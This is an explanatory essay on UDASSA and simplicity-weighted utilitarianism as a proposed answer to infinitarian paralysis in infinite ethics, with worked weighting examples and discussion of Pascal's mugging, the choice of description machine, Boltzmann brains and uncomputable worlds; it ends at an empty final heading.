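# UDASSA and simplicity weights as an answer to infinitarian paralysis

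## The problem of infinite totals and where UDASSA came from

UDASSA, short for "universal distribution" and "absolute self-selection assumption", is a proposal about how to reason in a universe that may contain infinitely many observers. Wei Dai proposed it in the late 1990s to address a question about evidence, which was how to decide which of these observers you should expect to be. Others have since applied the idea to ethics, where infinite worlds cause problems for any theory that adds up welfare.

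If infinitely many people each have welfare 1, their total welfare is infinite. Raising ten of them from 1 to 2 adds ten to the total, but infinity plus ten is still infinity. Anyone who ranks acts by the total welfare they lead to must therefore treat helping the ten and ignoring them as equally good. The same is true of harming ten people, or ten billion, because the total is still infinite.

If some of the people are suffering, there may be no total at all. In his survey *On infinite ethics* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of a world with infinitely many people at welfare +2 and infinitely many at −1. If we add them in repeating blocks of one +2 and two −1s, the running total goes 2, 1, 0, 2, 1, 0 and never settles. If we alternate single +2s with single −1s, it climbs without limit, and if we put three −1s after every +2, it falls without limit. All three lists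 can contain exactly the same people, because neither the +2s nor the −1s run out. The problem can remain even when the welfare levels shrink toward zero. The levels 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on add up to about 0.69 in that order, but a theorem of Bernhard Riemann's shows that they can be reordered to add up to any number. People don't come in an order, so it is hard to see how a sum that depends on one could measure how well off they are.

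The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the practical consequence "infinitarian paralysis". In *Infinite Ethics* (2011), he calls a world "canonically infinite" if, for some fixed positive amount, infinitely many local things in it (experiences, lives, societies) are good by at least that amount and infinitely many are bad by at least that amount. Human beings can do only a finite amount of good or harm, so nothing we do in such a world changes the total good or the total bad, and it is "always ethically indifferent what we do". Bostrom's example is that causing another holocaust would be on a par with preventing one.

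The problem arises even if we are unsure whether the world is infinite. Any non-zero probability of a canonically infinite world makes the expected amounts of good and bad infinite whichever act one picks, and Bostrom thought the cosmology of the time made an infinite world likely. Using averages instead of totals doesn't help, because a finite act cannot change the average over infinitely many people.

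Carlsmith is less alarmed by paralysis than Bostrom is. He proposes counting the welfare that an act adds instead of the total: "Size of drop, not size of bucket." Raising ten people from 1 to 2 adds 10, whatever the rest of the universe contains. This seems right as far as it goes, and it deals with the row of people, but it works only while the added welfare is finite. Someone might one day have to choose which of two infinite universes to create. And on evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what it is evidence for, our acts may already have infinite stakes. If endless near-copies of you face the choice you face, your donation is strong evidence that they all donate, and your holiday is evidence that they all go on holiday. The gains and losses are then both infinite, and adding them up runs into the same problem of order as adding up the total welfare of the universe.

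Infinite worlds still have to be compared with each other, but two principles that nearly everyone would accept lead to conflicting rankings. Pareto is the principle that a world better for some and worse for nobody is better. Neutrality is the principle that two worlds are equally good if their people can be paired off one to one at equal welfare. In an example that Carlsmith adapts from earlier work, every fourth person in an infinite line has welfare 1 and the others have 0. A second world has the same people, but every second person has 1. The second world is better by Pareto, since infinitely many people gain and nobody loses. But we can also pair the people at 1 in one world with those in the other, first with first, second with second, and so on, and do the same for the people at 0. This leaves nobody out, so the worlds are equally good by neutrality, and we can't keep both principles.

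Even a complete ranking of worlds would not be enough, because real choices are between probabilities of outcomes. We would also need a number for each world that we can multiply by a probability. Simplicity weights are an attempt to supply that number. Each person's welfare is multiplied by a weight, and the weights shrink quickly enough that an infinite line of people at welfare 1 has a finite score. Bostrom lists discounting among the possible repairs to theories that add up value, and simplicity weighting is an unusual form of it that discounts by length of description. It gives up neutrality, since swapping the fortunes of two people with different weights changes the score.

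### The terms

The weights come from the theory of computation. The definitions here mostly follow the programmer Hal Finney's *Summary of UDASSA*, which sets out the basic ideas in about a page.

A universal Turing machine is an abstract computer that can run any program. There are many such machines, and choosing one is like choosing a programming language, because it determines what each string of 0s and 1s does when run as a program. The description length of a thing, which mathematicians call its Kolmogorov complexity, is the number of bits in the shortest program that makes the chosen machine output it. A string of a million zeros has a short description, because a program can tell the machine to print 0 a million times. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than the record itself.

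Now suppose the machine reads random bits, each set by a coin toss. The universal distribution assigns to each thing the probability that the machine will output it. A particular ten-bit program comes up about once in a thousand tries and a particular twenty-bit program about once in a million, so things with short programs are much more likely. The probability of a thing is roughly one half to the power of its description length, so each extra bit of description roughly halves it. The formula is approximate because longer programs with the same output add a little to the probability.

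An observer-moment is a stretch of one observer's experience too short to contain a noticeable change. Finney gets observer-moments by dividing conscious experience into small enough units of time. To make sense of an experience's description length, Issa Rice's wiki page *UDASSA* suggests imagining a snapshot of a brain encoded in some standard format. The result is a long string of bits, and the universal distribution assigns weights to strings of bits.

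The last ingredient is the absolute self-selection assumption (ASSA), which is that you should reason as if your present observer-moment were drawn at random from all observer-moments. Finney describes it as a variant of Bostrom's principle that you should reason as if you were drawn at random from all observers.

"At random" cannot mean "with equal chances" if there are infinitely many moments to draw from. Dai (1999) made this point in *Re: reasoning under computational limitations*, in an argument with Bostrom. Probabilities have to add up to 1, but equal chances for infinitely many observers would add up to infinity if each chance were positive and to zero if each were zero. On Dai's view, an infinite universe is possible, but you can't be equally likely to be anyone in it. UDASSA is the ASSA with the draw made from the universal distribution, whose weights add up to at most 1 however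 many observer-moments there are.

Finney strongly suspects, though he does not prove, that the shortest program for an observer-moment has two parts. The first generates a whole universe from its laws and starting conditions, and the second, the pointer, picks out one observer-moment within that universe. A bit-by-bit listing of a brain state would be enormous, whereas the laws of physics may fit into a fairly short program. If Finney is right, two people in the same universe share the first part, so any difference between their weights comes from their pointers. An observer-moment also has more weight the more copies of it a universe contains, because more programs output it.

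Finney admits that because the universal distribution covers every pattern of information, a random draw from it might seem to make you a table or the number 3. He answers by considering only things similar to us in nature and complexity, but this restriction is vague. Using the weights in ethics avoids this problem, because although the number 3 has a very short description and so a large weight, it has no welfare for the weight to multiply.

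### How the idea developed

In January 1998, Dai started the everything-list, a mailing list for discussing "the idea that all possible universes exist". One question he proposed in his announcement was whether we should expect the universe to have infinitely many observers. That June, Dai (1998), in *possibilities for I and Q*, listed four ways to assign probabilities to what he called observer-instants. One was to make the probability of each instant proportional to its probability under the universal distribution, which is essentially UDASSA, though Dai didn't use that name. Two of the others applied the universal distribution to worlds and then counted the observers in each world. Dai noted that both are ill-defined unless every world contains only finitely many observers. Weighting observer-instants directly has no such restriction, which later made it attractive for infinite ethics.

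Finney posted his account, *UD + ASSA* (Finney 2005), to the same list on 10 July 2005, after another member asked people to summarise their favourite theories. He treats the universal distribution as the basic fact about what exists, and the ASSA as a looser principle that connects this fact to experience. Five days later, in *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, he credited Dai with the picture of a universe plus a program that locates the observer. He also discussed several difficulties, including that different universal machines give different weights and that universes no computer could simulate get no weight.

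The computer scientist Paul Christiano came to the idea separately and proposed in *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse* (2011) that the probability of an experience falls exponentially with the complexity of specifying it. He wrote that the usual approach is to apply a simplicity prior to universes and then some other rule to the observers inside them, but he wanted to apply the prior directly to experiences. Dai replied in the comments that this had been his own main approach "until I gave it up in favor of UDT", and Christiano added a note to the post saying that his idea was exactly Dai's. Rice, who pieced together this history, dates the post to 2 April 2011 and a second post, which uses the name UDASSA, to 11 April.

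In a comment on the second post, Dai objected that UDASSA gives only an absolute distribution over observer-moments, with no good way to turn it into probabilities for what you will experience next. If someone copies you and then copies the copy, the theory doesn't determine whether you should expect to end up as the original with probability 1/2 or 1/3. Dai had already written in 1998 that probabilities of the form "I will observe X" need a separate theory of personal identity, which he set aside.

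Dai gave up UDASSA for updateless decision theory (UDT), in which you choose the policy that does best across all the worlds you might be in, without first working out which one you are in. An early form of UDT appears in *no need for anthropic reasoning* (Dai 2001), a message sent in February 2001, more than four years before Finney's write-up. Dai imagines an oracle built to pursue some goal, such as social welfare, by answering questions. Faced with a question, the oracle finds every instance of itself, in any world, that is considering the same question. For each possible answer, it works out what would follow if all those instances gave it, then gives the best answer. Dai suggests that people can do the same. If you are offered a bet on a coin, you can ask what happens overall if everyone in your position takes it, without asking how likely it is that you are in a world where the coin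 landed heads.

### From self-location to moral weight

Finney and Christiano present UDASSA as an account of which observer-moment you should expect to be. A response to paralysis instead needs an account of how much each observer-moment counts when adding up the value of a world. How likely I am to be someone can differ from how much that person counts. For example, I may be quite sure that I am not a certain stranger and still think that the stranger's pain matters as much as mine.

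One way to connect them is to value a world by the welfare you should expect if you were going to live through one randomly chosen observer-moment. In a finite world where every moment is equally likely, this is average welfare. If the chances come from the universal distribution instead, it is a sum in which each moment's welfare counts in proportion to its weight. Christiano described something like this in the comments on *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse*. He explained that he has a built-in preference over probability distributions of moments he might experience, and that the basis of his morality is to use this preference to compare different people's interests. To do this, he first needed a distribution over observer-moments.

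Simplicity-weighted utilitarianism adds up weighted welfare rather than averaging it, so the draw has to include a chance of being nobody in the world. Suppose a world contains one observer-moment with weight 1/4 and welfare 1, and we add a second with weight 1/8 and welfare 1. If the draw must land on somebody in this world, expected welfare is a weighted average, and adding the happy moment doesn't change it from 1. If the draw may also land outside the world, and we count that as 0, expected welfare rises from 1/4 to 3/8.

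The other bridge is to choose a policy before knowing who one is, as in updateless decision theory. The weights then need not be probabilities. Dai's *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009) considers four readings of probability. On the last, all possible worlds are real and the numbers attached to them represent how much one cares about each. Dai leans towards this reading because it best tolerates arbitrariness. Choosing weights without further justification is a problem for a theory of what is true, but perhaps not for a statement of what one values. The essay discusses weights on worlds, and extending the reading to observer-moments gives the moral view directly.

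With the lottery, the moral weights are only as good as the case for expecting to be an easily described observer, and they also depend on the assumption that imagining being dealt a place in a world is a fair way to value it. The policy choice needs no claim about what to expect, but it does need a reason to care more about people who are easier to describe. In an exchange with Dai, *relevance of the real measure* (2001), Finney considered a gambler who cares only about what happens in the unlikely outcome and bets accordingly. He allowed that this is rational in a sense, but the gambler is still likely to live through the other outcome, so Finney concluded that measure is not a parameter to set as one likes. David Matolcsi takes the opposite view in *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* (2026). He holds that no "reality fluid" makes some versions of a person more real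 than others, and that which of them to help is a value judgement.

Carlsmith's essay on infinite ethics criticises a moral view he calls simplicity-weighted utilitarianism. He had heard it "floating around amongst Bay Area folks" but could not find it written up, so he reconstructed it from conversation. He mentions UDASSA as a closely related view about self-location, which he thinks some people combine with something like updateless decision theory to reach similar conclusions. Someone who uses UDASSA only to predict what they will observe is not committed to the moral view.

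## How to assign the weights and add up an infinite world

Simplicity-weighted utilitarianism needs a rule for turning a world into a number. The rule has four steps.

1. Choose a universal Turing machine whose programs are prefix-free, which means that no program is the beginning of another.
2. For each observer-moment x, find every program that makes the machine output x.
3. Give each of these programs the weight 2^(−n), where n is its length in bits, and add the weights up. The sum is m(x), the simplicity weight of x.
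4. Multiply each observer-moment's weight by its welfare, u(x), and add up the products.

The score of a world is the sum of m(x)·u(x) over all the observer-moments in it.

For example, suppose a toy machine has only three programs, 0, 10 and 110, so it is far from universal. Programs 0 and 110 output the same observer-moment, which has welfare 2, and program 10 outputs another, which has welfare −1. The first moment has weight 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8, and the second has weight 1/4. A world that contains both moments has a score of 5/8 × 2 − 1/4 × 1 = 1.

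A universal machine has infinitely many programs, but their weights have a finite sum. If the machine is fed coin tosses, the chance that the tosses begin with a particular n-bit program is 2^(−n), which is that program's weight. No program is the beginning of another, so one series of tosses can't begin with two programs. The weights are therefore the chances of mutually exclusive events, which can't add up to more than 1. This is Kraft's inequality. Grouping the programs by what they output doesn't change the total, so the weights m(x) also sum to at most 1. They can sum to less, because some tosses produce no output. On the toy machine they sum to 7/8, and the missing 1/8 is the chance of tossing 111.

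Suppose every observer-moment has welfare between −B and B. The score is the sum of these welfares, each multiplied by its weight. Because the weights sum to at most 1, the score also lies between −B and B, however many observer-moments there are. The order of addition doesn't affect the score either, because Riemann's reordering trick works only if the positive terms add up to infinity and the negative terms to minus infinity, and here both sums are finite.

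Nobody can carry out the second step in full. Some programs run forever without any output, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell which ones. We can run more and more programs for longer and longer, adding the weight of each one that outputs x. The total rises towards m(x), but we never know how far below m(x) it still is. Finney accepts in *Summary of UDASSA* that the universal distribution is uncomputable, and he considers approximations good enough for his purposes. In practice, people who reason about simplicity weights use simpler codes or guess which programs are short.

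### Universes and pointers

Suppose Finney is right that the shortest programs consist of a description of a universe followed by a pointer to a person in it. If the description takes *a* bits and the pointer takes *b* bits, the program contributes 2^(−*a*−*b*) to that person's weight. Someone whose pointer is ten bits longer than another person's in the same universe has about a thousandth of that person's weight.

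An infinite universe may itself take very few bits to describe, but most of its inhabitants need long pointers, because there are only finitely many short strings of bits. If the moments of its history are numbered, for example, specifying an arbitrary fifty-digit number takes about 165 bits.

Without pointers, weighting each universe by its simplicity and counting all its inhabitants equally can still give an infinite total. One universe with infinitely many happy people is enough, since any positive weight times infinity is infinity. Matolcsi points out that the total can be infinite even if every universe is finite, because the number of inhabitants can grow faster than the weights shrink. Suppose that for every n there is a universe with an n-bit description and 4^n people at welfare 1. Its weight is 2^(−n), so it contributes 2^n to the total, which grows without limit as n increases.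 Such populations don't need exotic laws, because a few extra bits in a program can replace a large number with a vastly larger one.

With pointers, the inhabitants share their universe's weight instead of each receiving all of it. Kraft's inequality again implies that the weights of the pointers within one universe sum to at most 1. A universe with an a-bit description therefore contributes at most B·2^(−a), whatever its population.

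For practical choices, it helps to keep the two parts separate. If the weight of the universe counted towards its score, a heaven would be worth very little just because its laws were complicated. On the view Carlsmith describes, we weight only the locations within a world, then multiply the world's score by the probability that the world comes about, as in any other decision under uncertainty. The scores below therefore use only the pointers.

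Finney's guess may be wrong, since the shortest programs might not divide neatly into a universe and a pointer. The formula doesn't depend on the guess, because it counts every program regardless of structure. But if programs don't divide this way, it becomes very hard to say which of two people has the larger weight.

### A row of numbered rooms

In *On infinite ethics*, Carlsmith illustrates the view with an infinite row of rooms numbered in binary, starting at 0. He gives each room the weight 1/2^(bits+1), where "bits" is the number of digits in the room's number. Rooms 0 and 1 get 1/4 each, the next two get 1/8 each, and the four after that get 1/16 each. He says that if every room holds one person at welfare 1, the total is 1.

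The total is infinite. The two one-digit rooms contribute 1/2. The two two-digit rooms add 1/4, as do the four three-digit rooms and the eight four-digit rooms. From then on, each extra digit halves the weight of a room but doubles the number of rooms, so the sum keeps growing by 1/4 forever. The total can grow without limit because the door numbers are not prefix-free. The number 1 is the beginning of 10, 11 and 100, so a machine that has just read a 1 can't detect whether the number is finished. Kraft's inequality therefore doesn't guarantee a finite total.

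In his doctoral thesis, *A Stranger Priority*, Carlsmith (2022) returns to discounting without mentioning the error. He drops the door numbers and gives the first person weight 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/4 and so on. These weights do have a finite sum. A world where everyone is at 1 scores 2, and a world where everyone is at 2 scores 4. But this discounts people by their position in the row, and the weights fall much faster than they would if they were based on the length of a door number. The twenty-first person gets about a millionth of the first person's weight.

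We can repair the original example with a small change, writing room numbers in a code that shows where each number ends. The Elias gamma code is a standard one. To encode a room number, we add one to it, write the result in binary, and put zeros in front, one fewer than the result has digits. A machine can then count the zeros to find out how many digits follow.

| Rooms | Codewords | Weight of each room | Weight of the whole block |
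|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1–2 | 010, 011 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 3–6 | 00100 to 00111 | 1/32 | 1/8 |
| 7–14 | 0001000 to 0001111 | 1/128 | 1/16 |

Each block after the first has half the weight of the one before, so all the weights sum to exactly 1. They fall much more slowly than the weights in the thesis. The twenty-first person, in room 20, has 1/256 of the first person's weight.

If everyone in the row is at welfare 1, the world now scores 1. Raising one person from 1 to 2 adds 1/2 to the score if that person is in room 0, and 1/32 if they are in room 3. Every benefit to anyone in the row raises the score, so the infinitarian paralysis is gone. The drawback is that the same benefit counts sixteen times as much in room 0 as in room 3, and moving people between rooms can change the score even if nobody's welfare changes.

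The weights also settle the conflict between Pareto and neutrality in favour of Pareto, as long as the scores are finite. In the first of the two worlds, every fourth person has welfare 1, and in the second, every second person does. Everyone else has 0. If both patterns start from room 0, the first world scores 9/16 and the second scores 3/4, so the second is better, as Pareto requires. The scores are ordinary numbers, so we can also use them to compare gambles. A fair coin toss between a row where everyone is at 1 and a row where everyone is at 0 has an expected score of 1/2, which is slightly worse than getting the first world for certain.

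Worlds with infinitely many happy and infinitely many suffering people get a definite score too. If the people in even-numbered rooms have welfare +2 and those in odd-numbered rooms have welfare −1, the score is 5/4 whatever order we add the terms in.

The gamma code is only a stand-in for the universal distribution. It uses 665 bits to write a 1 followed by a hundred zeros, but a universal machine can compute that number with a fairly short program. The universal distribution therefore gives a few distant rooms with simple numbers far more weight than their neighbours, and how much more depends on the machine.

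### When welfare outgrows the weights

All these scores are finite because nobody's welfare exceeds some limit B. Carlsmith's first objection in *On infinite ethics* is that without such a limit, scores can be infinite again. Suppose that each person's welfare is 1 divided by their weight. With the gamma code, this means welfare 2 in room 0, 8 in rooms 1 and 2, 32 in the next four rooms, and so on. Each person then adds exactly 1 to the score, so the score is infinite. Multiplying everyone's welfare by a million would make them all far better off, but the score would still be infinite, so the rule can't rank the second world above the first. The rule therefore violates Pareto, and any chance of such a world again outweighs everything finite.

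With the gamma code, even a row with welfare levels 1, 2, 3 and so on has an infinite score, because every block of rooms after the first adds at least 5/8. The steeper discount in the thesis gives the same row a score of 4, but it can still give an infinite score if welfare grows faster. Carlsmith shows this with welfare that doubles from each person to the next. If we make every second person's welfare negative in that example, the terms alternate between +1 and −1, and the score again depends on the order of addition. For any weights that are positive for infinitely many people, some welfare levels grow quickly enough to make the sum infinite.

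Carlsmith reports a reply from discussion with Christiano. The weights apply to observer-moments, and a single moment may hold only a limited amount of pleasure or pain, even though a life can last any length of time. On this view, an immortal with welfare 1 every day is like the row of rooms, with days in place of people. Later days mostly need longer pointers, so the immortal's whole life has a finite score.

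A weaker version of the reply puts no limit on a moment's welfare but says that more intense moments are harder to specify, so their weights shrink fast enough to offset their welfare. This seems unlikely to work, because a very short program can compute a very large number. If there were a fixed recipe for building a moment with welfare N, for any N, then a short program could compute some gigantic N and follow the recipe. The moment's weight would be small, but not nearly small enough to offset its welfare. So the reply needs a limit on how much welfare a moment can hold.

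Carlsmith calls the reply "a dodge". He thinks it amounts to "denying the hypothetical, rather than handling it", given that philosophers discuss worlds with levels like 1, 2, 3 all the time. He also doubts that we know how much can fit inside an experience.

Carlsmith is right that a limit on welfare is an extra assumption, and simplicity weights don't make it more likely to be true. It is plausible for human brains, which are finite and have a limited number of states. It is less secure for every mind that could exist in any universe, since for any given mind one can imagine a larger one. But unlimited welfare causes trouble even with a single person. Consider a lottery that creates one person, with a 1/2 chance that their welfare is 2, a 1/4 chance that it is 4, a 1/8 chance that it is 8, and so on. The expected welfare is infinite, although every possible result is finite. Anyone who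 maximises expected welfare has to deal with such lotteries, and limiting welfare is a familiar way to do so. The assumption is therefore less ad hoc than Carlsmith's word "dodge" suggests, though someone who rejects it cannot rely on the weights to keep scores finite.

### Pascal's mugging

In the thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks you for five dollars and promises to use magic powers to create a huge number of happy people. You are almost certain that he is lying. But if the value of his promise is proportional to the number of people, he can always name a number large enough to outweigh your doubts. A common example is 3^^^3, a tower of exponents made of about 7.6 trillion 3s.

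If welfare has a limit, simplicity weights make large numbers of people matter much less. Suppose the promised people are so hard to find individually that every program for one of them must first point to the whole group, which takes g bits, and then to a member. The weights of the pointers within the group sum to at most 1, so the group's total weight is at most 2^(−g), however many people it contains. A mugger who wants to offer more has to promise people who are easier to point to. In the row of rooms, seven people at welfare 1 score 7/8 if they occupy the first seven rooms, and filling all the infinitely many rooms raises the score only to 1.

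The weights deal with one of Carlsmith's examples of fanaticism in the same way. By fanaticism he means accepting extreme costs for a tiny probability of a sufficiently large payoff. In *On infinite ethics* he imagines a miserable world and two buttons. The blue button is certain to create a utopia that lasts for trillions of years. The red button has a chance of one in Graham's number, which is far larger than 3^^^3, of creating a utopia that lasts forever. If infinite utopias have infinite value, the red button is better. But if we give each year of utopia the same welfare and weight the years with the gamma code, the first 1.1 trillion years have all but about a trillionth of the total weight. The eternal utopia is then barely better than the long one, so the blue button is much better than the red one.

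Matolcsi uses the weights to refuse the mugger. He could spend the five dollars on an ice cream instead. In valuing that pleasure, he counts everyone in a situation like his whose decision strongly correlates with his, and he guesses that together they have a share of the total weight that isn't entirely negligible. No promise can involve more than the total weight, so the mugger can't be offering something 3^^^3 times better than ice cream.

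This works against 3^^^3, but much smaller multiples are still alarming. If your weight is w and losing the money lowers your welfare by c units, paying lowers the score by wc. Creating happy people can raise the score by at most B, so the promise can be worth at most B/(wc) times what you would lose. This limit is finite, but it can be huge because w may be tiny. Suppose it takes 200 bits to point to you and 150 bits to point to the promised group. The group may then have 2^50 times your weight, or about a quadrillion. If each member would gain as much as you would lose, you should pay if you think the chance that the mugger is honest is above one in a quadrillion.

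Counting correlated decisions together, as Matolcsi does, raises w and so lowers the limit. The size of the drop depends on how many other people's choices are correlated with yours. He believes the weights also give sensible answers for more modest promises, but he doesn't work through the details.

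## How to check whether the description language decides the answer

The gamma code was a choice, and so is any universal machine used instead. In *On infinite ethics*, Carlsmith calls the machine that determines the weights "arbitrarily-chosen" and says he can't tell which discounts a given machine implies. If another machine would reverse the ranking of two worlds, the ranking depends partly on the choice of machine.

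The usual defence is a theorem that the weights given by any two universal machines agree up to a constant factor. Any universal machine can run the programs of any other if it first reads a translator, a fixed string that lets it interpret them. Suppose machine U needs a translator of c bits to run machine V's programs. Every n-bit program for V then becomes a program of n + c bits for U with the same output, so U gives each observer-moment at least 2^(−c) times the weight that V gives it. If V needs a translator of d bits to run U's programs, U's weight is also at most 2^d times V's. The numbers c and d are the same for every observer-moment, so these bounds are constant.

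Finney called this agreement "a good sign" in July 2005 but worried that it was not enough. One machine might make heads more likely than tails and another might do the opposite, and "they can't both be right". He hoped a particular machine would someday turn out to be the obvious "unit UTM", with all the others as variants of it, though he admitted this sounded unlikely. Dai (2007) wrote in *against UD+ASSA, part 2* that we don't even know what a justification for choosing one machine would look like.

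### What a constant factor leaves open

The constant can be enormous. Markus Müller gives an extreme example in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*. Let s be the record of a million coin tosses, which almost certainly has a weight of about 2^(−1,000,000) on an ordinary machine. A second machine outputs s if the first bit of its input is 0, and otherwise runs the rest of the input as the ordinary machine would. This machine can still run every program, so it is universal, but it gives s a weight of more than 1/2. It seems unnatural, but the theory has no formal criterion for calling it that. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes a programming language that uses the same trick, and concludes that a stable definition is hard to find without some theory of which languages to allow.

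A much milder change can reverse a ranking. In the row of rooms, room 0 has a weight of 1/2. The gamma codeword for room 1000 has 19 bits, so that room has a weight of 1/524,288. Suppose the person in room 0 is at +1, the person in room 1000 is at −1 and everyone else is at 0. The score is just under 1/2, so this world ranks above one where everyone is at 0. If we swap only those two codewords, the score becomes almost −1/2 and the world ranks below it. The ranking reverses even though no room's weight changes by more than a factor of 2^18, so the weights under the two codes are equal up to a constant factor. The gamma code is not a universal machine, but we can make the same swap on one by adding a last step that exchanges the outputs "room 0" and "room 1000".

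The theorem does settle very lopsided cases. Suppose a change brings some people gains and others losses, and on machine U the weighted gains are G and the weighted losses are L. On machine V, the gains are at least 2^(−d)·G and the losses are at most 2^c·L, so the gains also outweigh the losses on V if G is more than 2^(c+d) times L. With two translators of 100 bits each, the gains on U have to outweigh the losses by about 10^60 to one. Few real choices are like that. If you can help only one of two strangers on the same street, the lengths of their pointers may well be close enough that the choice of machine determines which of them counts for more.

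The constant matters less in prediction, where the weights are only a starting point. Suppose a machine initially gives a false theory a million times the weight of the true one. If the true theory makes each observation twice as likely as the false one does, twenty observations cancel that factor. People who use the universal distribution for prediction therefore often just pick a machine. Müller does this in a later paper, *Law without law* (2017), noting that the resulting measures don't depend too much on the choice.

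Matolcsi isn't satisfied even with this. In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, he imagines a friend who thinks there is a 50% chance that Bigfoot is in the next room. This belief is reasonable on some universal machine whose language has Bigfoot's presence there built in. Unlimited evidence would bring the two friends to agree, but Matolcsi has to decide now whether to go into the room.

Observations can't correct moral weights, even slowly. We can find out who is in room 1000 and how well her life is going, but we can't observe whether her welfare should count for 1/524,288 or 1/2.

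### Müller's attempt to remove the choice

If no single machine is the right one, we might average over all of them and give the unnatural ones little influence. Müller tried to find a natural way to do this, starting from the idea that unnatural machines are hard to imitate. The machine with s built in can imitate the ordinary machine after reading a single 1, but the ordinary machine has to read about a million bits, including all of s, to imitate the unnatural one.

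He turned this idea into a random walk, which starts at any universal machine and feeds it a random bit. After reading the bit, the machine treats the rest of its input as some machine, usually a different one, would treat its whole input. The walk moves to that machine and repeats the step, avoiding any bit that leads to a non-universal machine. If the walk spent a stable share of its time at each machine in the long run, the shares would measure how natural the machines are, and we could use them to average the machines' weights.

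Müller proved that no such shares exist. He constructed an endless chain of universal machines, in which the first reads one bit, the second reads two, and so on. Each machine turns into the next unless all the bits it reads are 0, so the chance of leaving the chain is 1/2 at the first machine, 1/4 at the second and 1/8 at the third. A walk that begins at the first machine has about a 29% chance of staying on the chain forever. This chance of never returning is enough to make every machine's long-run share zero.

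A second proof in the paper helps explain the failure. For every universal machine, there are others that run the same programs but relabel the outputs. Müller's method treats all these machines alike, so it can't favour one label over another and would have to give infinitely many outputs the same weight. This is impossible for the reason Dai gave against equal chances for infinitely many observers. Simplicity weights can have a finite sum only because they favour some labels, and the choice of machine determines which.

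Some smaller sets of machines do have stable shares. But relabelling the outputs of every machine in such a set gives another set that works just as well, with different weights. Swapping rooms 0 and 1000 is one such relabelling. Müller argues that every other method will face the same ambiguity, though he proves this only for his own.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) treats the choice of machine as a choice of how to encode programs, and suggests that a natural encoding is easier to argue for than a natural machine. Requiring a natural encoding could rule out a code that makes a special exception for room 1000, but it helps less when several sensible encodings disagree. Müller gives the example of a box of gas, whose state we can record with the positions first or the velocities first. Similarly, we could locate a person by date and then place, or start from the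 nearest large galaxy. If one scheme needs just one bit more than another to locate a given person, it gives her half the weight.

### Boltzmann brains

Scientists expect the universe to end in a heat death, after which atoms drift without order. If this state lasts forever, atoms will very occasionally come together by chance to form a working brain, called a Boltzmann brain. There would be infinitely many of these brains and only finitely many ordinary ones. If all brains count equally, you should expect to be a Boltzmann brain, and ordinary lives make no difference to the total.

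Matolcsi argued at first that simplicity weights make Boltzmann brains negligible, because they form so late that specifying when takes a huge number of bits. For a rough estimate, we can number the moments of history and weight them with the gamma code. All the moments after the first 2^k − 1 then have a combined weight of 2^(−k). A human brain has roughly 10^26 atoms. If it takes about 2^(10^26) moments for a copy of your brain to form by chance, all the moments from then on have a combined weight of about 2^(−10^26).

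The commenter Kaarel pointed out that a pointer doesn't need to include a date. A program can find you in the ordinary way and then search the heat death for the first copy of you, which takes only slightly more bits than finding you. If the search instruction is 20 bits long, the copy has about a millionth of your weight, which is vastly more than 2^(−10^26). Matolcsi accepted the correction but thinks the paradox is still largely resolved, since the weight is small and we can't do much for Boltzmann brains anyway.

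Kaarel also noted that when the gap is only about 20 bits, some fairly simple machines will reverse it. On such a machine, programs might search the heat death by default and need extra bits to turn the search off, which would give the Boltzmann copy more weight than you. Matolcsi's point that we can't help these brains lets us ignore them in most decisions, but not when we compare whole worlds. Whether a universe that goes on forever is better than one that stops could depend on the machine's default search.

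### Single moments or distributions

Matolcsi also worries about how the weights treat chance. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a quantum event happens in some branch of the universe. To point to one branch, a program has to list its results, which takes many bits unless a short program can generate them. Most of the weight would then seem to go to branches whose results only look random. Finney noticed this problem in 2005 and considered whether a pseudo-random number generator produces all the quantum randomness in our universe.

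Matolcsi's solution lets programs describe probability distributions over moments. For example, "Choose a branch according to the quantum probabilities" is a short description. Each distribution gets a weight based on the length of its description and divides that weight among the moments it covers.

This changes less than it appears to, because the original rule already adds up the weights of all programs that output a moment, which gives random branches a large combined weight. Suppose 1,000 quantum coin tosses determine a branch, and a 30-bit instruction makes the machine read the results from the next 1,000 bits. Each branch gets a weight of 2^(−1,030), but there are 2^1,000 branches, so together they get 2^(−30). In general, the two approaches give the same weights up to a constant factor.

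So on either approach, you shouldn't be surprised to find yourself in a random branch. But in ethics we also have to compare individuals. If a 50-bit program generates the results in one particular branch, a person there has about 2^980 times the weight of a similar person in a typical branch.

Thinking in terms of distributions also gives Boltzmann brains more weight. An equal-chance draw from all the brains that form in the first 3^^^3 years takes few bits to describe, and almost all of these are Boltzmann brains. Matolcsi replies that most Boltzmann brains observe chaos, so the order you see is overwhelming evidence that you aren't one. That is a good answer to the question of who you are, but in ethics any welfare the chaotic brains have still counts toward the score, and learning that you aren't one of them doesn't reduce their weight.

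### Worlds that no machine can compute

No Turing machine can simulate a world that contains a halting oracle, a device that correctly determines whether any given program will ever stop. The universal distribution therefore gives such a world probability zero. Finney credited this objection to Dai and took it seriously, because a probability of zero is right only if we are absolutely certain that halting oracles can't exist.

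Dai later emphasised that computation is only a small part of mathematics. He tried basing the weights on the length of a thing's description in formal set theory, which covers much more of mathematics. But he had to choose a set theory, and the measure still excluded a device that could decide every set-theoretic statement. He also feared that people would program the universal distribution into an AI, which could then never accept that anything uncomputable exists, whatever it observed.

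Simplicity-weighted utilitarianism can avoid part of this problem by using the machine only to give the addresses of a world's inhabitants. The machine then doesn't have to compute what happens in that world. We can therefore give a world with a halting oracle some positive probability, and its inhabitants can have positive weights as long as they have addresses.

Larger infinities are harder to handle. Carlsmith mentions worlds with one person for every real number. There are only as many programs as there are whole numbers, so almost everyone in such a world has no pointer and a weight of zero. Making one of these people better off wouldn't change the score, which violates Pareto. Any other set of weights with a finite sum would have the same problem, because it can't contain more positive weights than there are whole numbers.

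### Weights as a way of caring

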